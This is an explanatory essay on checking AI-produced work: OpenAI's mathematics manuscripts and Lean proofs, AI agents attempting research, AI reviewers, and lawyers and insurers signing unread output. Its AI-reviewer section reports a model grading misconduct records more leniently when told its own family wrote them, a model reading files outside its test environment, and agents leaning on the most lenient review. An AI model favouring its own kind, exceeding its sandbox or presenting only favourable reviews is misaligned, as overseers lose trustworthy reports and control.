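The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not.

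OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. One day later it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

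Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found it. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have run the audit a few days earlier, before publishing. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others with the same care.

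Independent mathematicians have so far looked at small parts of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

Some of the writing makes checking harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems on the list, could not follow the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted, more positively, that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

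Reviewing the results takes far longer than producing them. OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so 216 results would use as much as 27 days of it. If an expert needed two weeks to check each result, checking all 216 would take one person more than eight years.

Mathematicians normally expect authors to do much of this work before anyone else sees a paper. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians, says authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. OpenAI came closer to this in August 2026, when it published ten results from its Astra model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company credited the arguments to the model but took responsibility for their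 correctness, which is a much stronger commitment than calling the October manuscripts raw data.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. They define the terms. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself.
2. They state the theorem: if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
3. They write the proof. Since *a* is even, it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, and in the same way *b* equals *s* + *s*. The number *r* + *s*, added to itself, gives *a* + *b*, which is therefore even.
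4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked, or from a few basic axioms. If the proof offered *r* × *s* in place of *r* + *s*, the kernel would reject it.

A research proof may run to many thousands of lines, but the kernel checks it in the same way and just as reliably. This check would catch a sign error like the one in the three withdrawn manuscripts, as long as the faulty step was part of the formal proof.

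Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved yet. The file still runs, with a warning, so a reviewer has to check that no "sorry" remains. Quartz (2026) reported a "sorry" count of zero for OpenAI's ten results in August. A zero count is not enough, because an author can also add a new axiom that assumes the hard part. A reviewer can run a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on in seconds.

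### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. Imagine that an AI system claims to have proved it and supplies a Lean proof of this statement:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0
```

In words, for every even number *n* above 2 there are primes *p* and *q* such that *n* − *p* − *q* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this is equivalent to *n* = *p* + *q*. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which include no negatives. Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 10 − 11 is 0.

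This makes the theorem easy to prove. For *n* = 10, let *p* and *q* both be 11. Then 10 − 11 is 0, and 0 − 11 is 0 again, as required. The same kind of choice works for every *n*, because there is always a larger prime, as Euclid showed. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the statement as written is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

A reviewer could find the problem by checking which primes the proof gives for 10, without reading the proof itself. It gives 11 and 11, which add up to 22. Replacing the last part of the statement with `n = p + q` would make it match the paper's claim, but the proof would no longer work.

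The mistake here is in one line, but the statement of a modern theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, and a slip in any of them can have the same effect. This is one reason to build theorems on shared definitions that specialists have already examined. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the construction of libraries of such definitions and that formal proof supplement existing practice.

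A formal proof can also be sound without verifying the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, along with a formal proof written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has not verified the paper's argument for it.

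### Whether a result is new, and whether it matters

A proof checker such as Lean cannot show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Emailing Bloom before the announcement would have exposed the mistake, which formal proofs of the results could not have revealed.

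Importance is harder to settle because experts can reasonably disagree about it. Mathematicians value a proof partly for what it teaches them, such as a technique they can use elsewhere. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Others quoted there thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

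Judging importance also requires knowing how the problems were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself. A system that chooses its own questions can pick ones that happen to be easy for it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Experts could then tell whether the successes include the problems that specialists considered hard.

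### Two research questions and two rejections

Most research can't be written in Lean, because its conclusions rest on experiments and judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without access to the paper, and its authors graded the result as if reviewing for the conference.

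The first paper, Personas, is about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second, TabPFN, is about detecting when changes in the data given to a certain kind of model make its predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access.

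The authors rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

The reviewers' main objection was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the Personas run, the agent tested traits that seemed hand-picked, using a small dataset it had barely justified. Both papers were also hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

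The agents did much of the other work well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. So a reviewer who reran the code and got the same numbers would have confirmed the reported results, but would still have had no reason to accept the conclusions. The expert has to ask whether the experiment was the right one and what else could explain the result.

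The reviewers were well placed to assess the papers because they had spent months on the same questions. But they do not meet the definition of an independent expert reviewer, because they wrote the questions and helped set the budgets. They were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these risks and released the reviews so that others could judge, though they withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original research was not yet public.

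Ordinary peer review would have been more independent but less informed. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted, the same problem Sutherland sees in OpenAI's release.

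Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. Both came from one field, and questions that need less creativity might suit agents better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, so the result probably does not depend on one model. Developers have released newer models since then. A larger study could mix agents' papers with unpublished papers by people, without telling reviewers which were which, to show how much knowing who wrote a paper affected the reviewers' scores.

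### The dispute over an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. An agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

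Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

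In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied training Claude on users' transcripts and said its biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic had acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it. No evidence has established that Mestre's work influenced the result.

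An expert would need different evidence for each part of this dispute. Mestre's dated notes and drafts could show whether his group recognised the pattern first, but not whether Claude arrived at it independently. Checking that would require records of what went into the model's training, who could read the conversations, and exactly what instructions the agents received, all of which Anthropic holds. A reviewer who searched only the published literature would find no earlier report of the pattern and might call the discovery new, which would be accurate about publications but unfair to Mestre if his account is right.

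Neither question affects the finding's value to biology. Anthropic's researchers have not established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary because they do not demonstrate gene editing.

### Who chose the experts, and what they could publish

Anthropic's press release quoted Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who called the work "genuinely intriguing". Zhang may well have thought so regardless of who asked him, but a company chooses which quotations go into its press release, so readers can learn very little from the absence of criticism there. To judge how far they can rely on an expert's opinion, readers need to know who chose the expert, who paid, what the expert could see, and whether a negative verdict would have been published.

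The advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the 722 manuscripts did well on most of these points. OpenAI approached some mathematicians about setting up an external board, but they decided to form their own group and invited the other members, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support. They can offer unsolicited advice and change their own membership, as Inc. Russia reports. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

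They used this freedom eight days after OpenAI announced the group, when the group recommended that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI went ahead with its release a week later. The group has no power over a company's decisions, and OpenAI had specified from the start that the group would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's research.

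The group's role was to advise OpenAI on how to release the proofs, not to check them, and it had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI described this role accurately. But a reader who sees nine eminent mathematicians' names beside 722 manuscripts could easily assume the mathematicians had read them, so a record of expert review should state which documents each expert examined and what they concluded.

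On 26 October, OpenAI announced a later proof, related to the Yang–Mills problem, another famous open question, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This spares other experts from working through a proof that may be wrong. Until then, however, the public cannot test the claim or find a flaw that all five physicists missed. Hansen's team was able to compare the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code without asking permission because OpenAI had published both.

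To get a credible estimate of how many of the 216 unformalised results are sound, a company could let a mathematical society draw 30 of them at random and choose the reviewers. The company would pay the same fee for any verdict, answer questions about how the model produced each result, and agree in advance on a date when the reviewers could publish whatever they found. If 10% of the 216 were flawed, a random 30 would include no flawed result only about 4% of the time, so if all 30 turned out to be sound, readers could be fairly confident that fewer than about 22 are wrong. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts do not support such an estimate, because he chose them by subject.

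### AI reviewers of AI research

Because so few experts are available, developers are also asking AI systems to review research produced by AI. An AI reviewer's accuracy on new research is much harder to measure than auto mode's 89% detection rate for dangerous commands, because nobody yet knows the right verdict on that research.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had several AI reviewers. One was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, which kept it from relying on the author's explanations. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts:

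| Paper | Objection from the original authors | Corresponding point in the final AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits seemed hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | One measure might be circular | A fixed word list might measure the topic rather than wordiness |
| TabPFN | A few failed tests could not support the general conclusion | Six hand-designed statistics did not establish that there was no advantage |
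| TabPFN | The paper added little to earlier work | The result largely confirmed what people already believed |

But the AI reviews listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. They responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its recommendation in their final reports. A review contract should therefore require the record to include every review of a proposal, so that the author cannot pass on only the most favorable one.

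Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A similar doubt applies to an informal test in Information Age, whose author asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results. ChatGPT called the result "a serious hallucination", but without an expert's verdict on the proof, we can't tell whether it was right.

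An AI reviewer may also favour work from its own model family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test for this bias. Claude graded records of an AI system behaving unacceptably, for example by misleading a user. It graded each record twice, once after being told that Claude had produced it and once after being told that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that the author was Claude, by an average of 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly.

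A bias that small would rarely change a decision if it were spread evenly across the grades. But the same average could also come from a few large shifts, since raising one grade in 50 by five points raises the average as much as raising every grade by 0.1.

The test measures only how the author label changes the grade. Suppose a record deserves a 2, but Claude gives it a 5 because Claude overlooks the same flaws as the model that produced the record. If the grade rises to 5.1 when Claude is named as the author, the test shows a bias of 0.1 but doesn't detect the three-point error. Hiding the author's name would remove only the 0.1. A second reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same things as the first, as with second readers in breast screening, so an organisation would do better to compare the AI reviewer's grades with those of independent experts.

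Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, review a near-final draft of the system card's section on whether the new models behave as intended. Mythos 5 could search many of the company's internal discussions and send other agents to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns, and told it to avoid earlier reviews of the same kind so they would not influence its answer.

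Mythos 5 judged the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but had reservations about what it left out. For instance, the draft reported an incident in which a model read files outside its test environment, but covered two other observations that staff had grouped with that incident only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe those two and considered them less concerning. It also defended two smaller omissions, and published the instructions, the review and its reply together.

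Anthropic published the criticism, which counts in favour of this arrangement, but the reviewer had little independence. Anthropic built the reviewing model, Mythos 5, wrote its instructions and decided what it could read. Anthropic also asked for a summary that left out commercially sensitive details and information that might help people misuse the models, so readers can't tell whether those limits removed anything important. It presents the review as an experimental source of extra assurance, and gave Mythos 5 no power to delay publication.

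Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 a narrow question. The model compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff had been saying to each other, much as Lean compares a proof with a formal statement. A faithful summary of those discussions would still omit any problem the staff had not noticed. Anthropic writes in the same document that external evaluators caught the incident with the files, and that the internal tests it describes there did not.

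## Signatures on unchecked work in courts and health insurance

Checking a new proof can take an expert weeks, but anyone with a legal database can check whether a court case exists in a minute or two. So when a brief (a written argument to a court) cites a case that no court ever decided, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up. These briefs are unusually clear examples of sign-off without review because the lawyer really did sign them. Many US courts have had to decide how to penalize such signatures. Journalists have reported the same failure on a much larger scale in health insurance, with doctors signing denials in batches.

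### Rule 11 as a review contract

Rule 11 belongs to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts. It requires a lawyer to sign every written motion and similar paper, unless the party has no lawyer. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs, files or later argues for a paper certifies four things:

- it has no improper purpose, such as causing delay;
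- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis.

The lawyer certifies all of this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but does not guarantee that it is right. A lawyer who misunderstands a decision after reading it carefully may still have complied with the rule, but one who cites a decision without opening it has left the accuracy of the citation to chance.

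Rule 11 specifies who is answerable and roughly what they must check. It doesn't set a minimum time for the check or require the signer to keep evidence of it. The signer also isn't independent, because they work for the client whose case the brief supports. Any independent check has to come from the judge or the opposing lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

A judge who finds a violation may impose a fine or another sanction, but no more than is needed to deter that lawyer and others in a similar position. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also start the process by ordering the lawyer to explain. The lawyer's firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional.

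The original 1938 rule required only "good ground", and in 1983 the committee that writes the rules concluded that it had not deterred abuse, as Goble notes in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*. The stricter version that followed added the duty to inquire and made sanctions compulsory. Under that version, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duty also bound clients who sign, in a case where a company's president had signed an application without a reasonable inquiry. The current text leaves sanctions to the judge's discretion.

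### A fine for the partner, none for the firm

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, has its own Rule 11 with very similar wording. On 22 January 2026, a senior partner at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief there. The judge described what happened next in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

Five days after the filing, the opposing lawyers reported fictitious citations, invented quotations and baseless legal claims. The next day the partner acknowledged the use of generative AI, admitted that he had not verified the citations, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, but the correction mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the claims. For example, it still cited one case as saying that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake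 aligned with it. Will found nothing like that in the case, which concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

In July, Will ordered the partner and the firm to explain themselves in sworn statements. The partner had to state who typed the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. He also had to say whether the paralegal's corrections reached the final version, which is what the digest is used to check in the backup example. A good review record would already have contained most of these answers.

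Will gave her decision on 13 November. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the partner had drafted and condensed arguments with a tool he was piloting, which the firm had not approved for general use. He then left the citations to a junior lawyer and the paralegal. Will called a signature "a certification to the tribunal" and held that the duty behind it is personal and cannot be delegated.

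A signer who knows that a draft contains AI-generated text must make sure that someone has read the cited cases and that the cases support the brief's claims. If nobody has, the signer is responsible. The signer need not look up every case personally, since Will accepted that lawyers routinely and properly rely on colleagues for that. A list giving the exact passage behind each claim would let a partner check several entries in a few minutes, which a note reading "cite-check complete" would not.

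The partner had to pay the $2,500 fine himself. Will weighed the partner's early attempts to shift blame against his later acceptance of full responsibility and his long record before the court. She considered more training redundant because he had already completed several ethics programmes on generative AI and had led training inside the firm. He also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he knew the risk.

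*Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) also reports that the firm paid nothing. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, and its 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its training. Will concluded that the firm had made reasonable efforts and should not suffer because one lawyer bypassed them.

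That seems fair as a judgement about blame, but the policy still failed as a control, even for someone who knew it better than almost anyone. In Jarmak's terms, the firm relied on an attentional gate. A mechanical gate, such as a filing system that rejects any brief without a completed list of checked passages, might have worked better.

### Signatures that added no check

A written review policy does not always protect a firm. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000, and the partner who drafted text for the brief another $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously". The drafter said she knew other partners would review her work, while the lead lawyer did not regard checking cases as part of his final review. Opposing lawyers found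 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief.

The Illinois rule, as written, was much like the Delaware one. But the Delaware firm could also show training and restrictions on tools, and the Illinois drafter had already been sanctioned by another court for false AI citations. Because the cases came before different courts, the comparison can't establish which of these differences mattered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama also criticized a firm that paid for AI tools and encouraged lawyers to use them, but did not explain how it enforced any policy on their use.

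Adding signers doesn't catch more errors if none of them checks the work. In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed two briefs with false citations, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held all five responsible. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes what each had done. One drafted a brief with ChatGPT and meant to check the citations later. His partners never read it. An associate made a few changes but had not been told to check the cases, and the local lawyer reviewed it only briefly.

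Local lawyers are especially exposed to this because courts often require a local lawyer to sign alongside lawyers from another state. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited invented cases in their filings. Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*, reports fines of $2,500 and $3,500 for the two out-of-state lawyers who prepared the filings, and $1,000 each for the two local lawyers who signed without reviewing them. The judge said the case showed the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp", as quoted in Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026).

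A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the judge found three lawyers at fault but did not fine the local one, who took responsibility although he said he had received the brief at the last minute. The late arrival explains why he did not check the brief, but it was also a good reason for him not to sign it.

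Judges also sign work they haven't checked. In Georgia, a trial judge adopted an order drafted mostly by a prosecutor, with citations that were irrelevant or invented. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the opposing lawyer had not noticed them either. The two checks that Rule 11 leaves room for, the opponent and the judge, had therefore both failed. The state's Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and told the judge to write a new ruling without help from either side.

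National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. His name on those papers is closer to a fabricated sign-off than a careless one.

### The price of the explanation

Three decisions from the autumn of 2026 carried very different penalties:

| Court | Penalty | What else counted against the lawyer |
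|---|---|---|
| Delaware Court of Chancery, 13 November | $2,500 fine | Blaming others at first, and an inadequate correction |
| Federal court in Massachusetts, 25 September | Removal from the case, and legal costs of up to $10,000 | False citations in three filings, and shifting excuses |
| Ohio Supreme Court, 24 November | Indefinite suspension | False statements to a judge, neglected clients and more than $647,000 unpaid |

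In Massachusetts, the judge found errors in about half the citations in the first brief. According to Goble, the lawyer's explanations included an earlier draft filed in haste before a vacation, typographical errors and the flu. Manganis (2026) reports in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* that the lawyer must pay the costs, while Goble says his firm must. In November, the judge refused to relax the sanctions, according to Muyskens (2026) in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*.

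The Ohio lawyer cited four cases that did not exist. When the judge asked whether she could vouch for them, she said no and called the brief an internal research draft. Her written reply then attributed invented quotations to five more cases. The state bar association's John Ferrell, quoted in WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026), found it striking that the court was also harsh on her for misrepresenting real cases. *Ohio Lawyer Suspended Amid Fake AI Cites, Unpaid $647K* (Connolly, 2026) reports that she had also mishandled clients' cases and left restitution and sanctions unpaid. Her suspension therefore does not show what penalty false citations alone would bring.

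Other courts have put great weight on candour. A federal appeals court suspended two California immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each after they had repeatedly denied that AI could have produced their errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a former federal prosecutor's lack of candour would ordinarily justify a serious sanction, but it only reprimanded him publicly because he had already suffered professionally.

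This gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly, which protects the court and the other side. But it also means that signing unchecked work often costs a few thousand dollars, while severe penalties tend to follow lying, repeat offenses or other misconduct. The smaller penalty may do little to deter a lawyer who expects to admit the mistake if caught.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Decisions on medical claims rarely get the scrutiny that an opposing law firm gives a court filing. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, who could sign off on a batch of denials without opening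 the patients' files.

Cigna's PxDx system applied fixed rules. It was not generative AI and invented nothing, so signing unread work predates chatbots. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and did not use AI. It said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, and that the denials were a very small share of all its claims. These are fair answers to the charge that a machine was withholding treatment, but they do not explain what a doctor could have judged in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose claim is denied after treatment may also still have to pay the bill.

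A better defence of the system is that reading each file might add little if the rule is sound. A doctor could spend a week examining the rule, approve it once and let the software apply it. But the insurer should then describe each result as an automatic denial under an approved rule, just as a software company might label a change "automated review only", because a doctor's name on a denial implies that a doctor considered that patient. Individual review is also supposed to catch the reason a particular patient needed a test, which codes can leave out.

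Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go forward, including claims based on plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

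### What California asks of the doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review care for medical necessity, so it doesn't matter whether a system like PxDx counts as AI. The law also applies to reviews after treatment. It does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law generally governs those plans.

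Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so. California already reserved such denials to licensed professionals, but the new law is more explicit about what they must review and consider: the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

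This requires more than a signature, because a doctor who accepts 50 denials from a list without opening a file has not considered any patient's history. The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and let the regulator inspect the software.

SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, does not limit how many cases a doctor may decide in a day, and does not require the record of each decision to show which documents the doctor opened. An insurer could therefore have the correct name and time recorded for 50 decisions without being able to show that any review took place. A fixed minimum would be crude, since one claim may need 30 seconds and another an hour. Logging which files the doctor opened, and for how long, would give a regulator evidence to check without slowing the easy cases.

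### Which remedies change what reviewers do

| Remedy | What it can expose or discourage | How sign-off without review can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | Signing and then blaming a colleague | The signer bets that nobody will look |
| Minimum checks | Claiming not to know what the review involved | The signer ticks every box |
| Time records | Approving faster than anyone can read | The signer leaves the file open |
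| Audits of random samples | Errors that nobody challenges | The auditor reads no more than the signer did |

Personal liability has the longest record, and the evidence for it is not encouraging. A Pennsylvania lawyer who had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions cited another made-up case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*, 2026). A New York judge found that repeated orders and the threat of sanctions had not stopped a lawyer from filing unchecked AI work, and she therefore entered judgment against his client (Mondaq, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*).

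These repeat offenders are not a fair sample, because a lawyer who becomes careful after a first fine never appears in a second case. Currier quotes a New York Times article about a database of such cases, whose creator at first found three or four a month and later often received that many in a day. The count had reached 509 by November 2025. This growth is also hard to interpret, because more lawyers were probably using AI over that period, and more people were looking for its mistakes. To judge whether sanctions deter lawyers, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations, and whether that share falls after sanctions.

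Small fines might not be enough by themselves to make lawyers check AI drafts. Suppose that checking a brief takes four hours and costs $1,600, that one unchecked AI draft in four contains a false citation, and that opponents notice 80% of those. With a fine of $2,500, the expected penalty for not checking is $500, less than a third of the cost of the check. Possible damage to a lawyer's reputation or licence can change this result, but only if the lawyer considers it before signing.

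Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or misstatement of the law. One brief had at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, which came to $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had reportedly introduced new office procedures, according to Law&Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*. The cap rewarded a change in how the office works, although the court could not yet know whether the change would last.

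Minimum checks work only if they specify who must check and how. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the New York lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. The Pennsylvania lawyer argued that his judge's standing order on AI had not clearly required a person to do the verification.

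Courts can also require an extra statement about AI with each filing. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) did this in its first decision on AI-drafted filings, requiring the statements from one litigant instead of imposing a fine. Davis and Marco (2025) discuss the decision in *Robo-Counsel*. The requirement makes the signer think about AI before filing, but someone who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with the statement.

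The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Perhaps lawyers have learned to check that a case exists but not to read it, or perhaps newer AI tools invent fewer cases. Either way, a rule that only requires signers to confirm that each case exists would miss many of the errors.

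Time records and audits are plausible remedies, but neither these court cases nor the reporting on Cigna tests them by comparing reviewers before and after they were introduced. A time record can prove that a review was impossibly fast, as the 1.2-second average did, but a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading.

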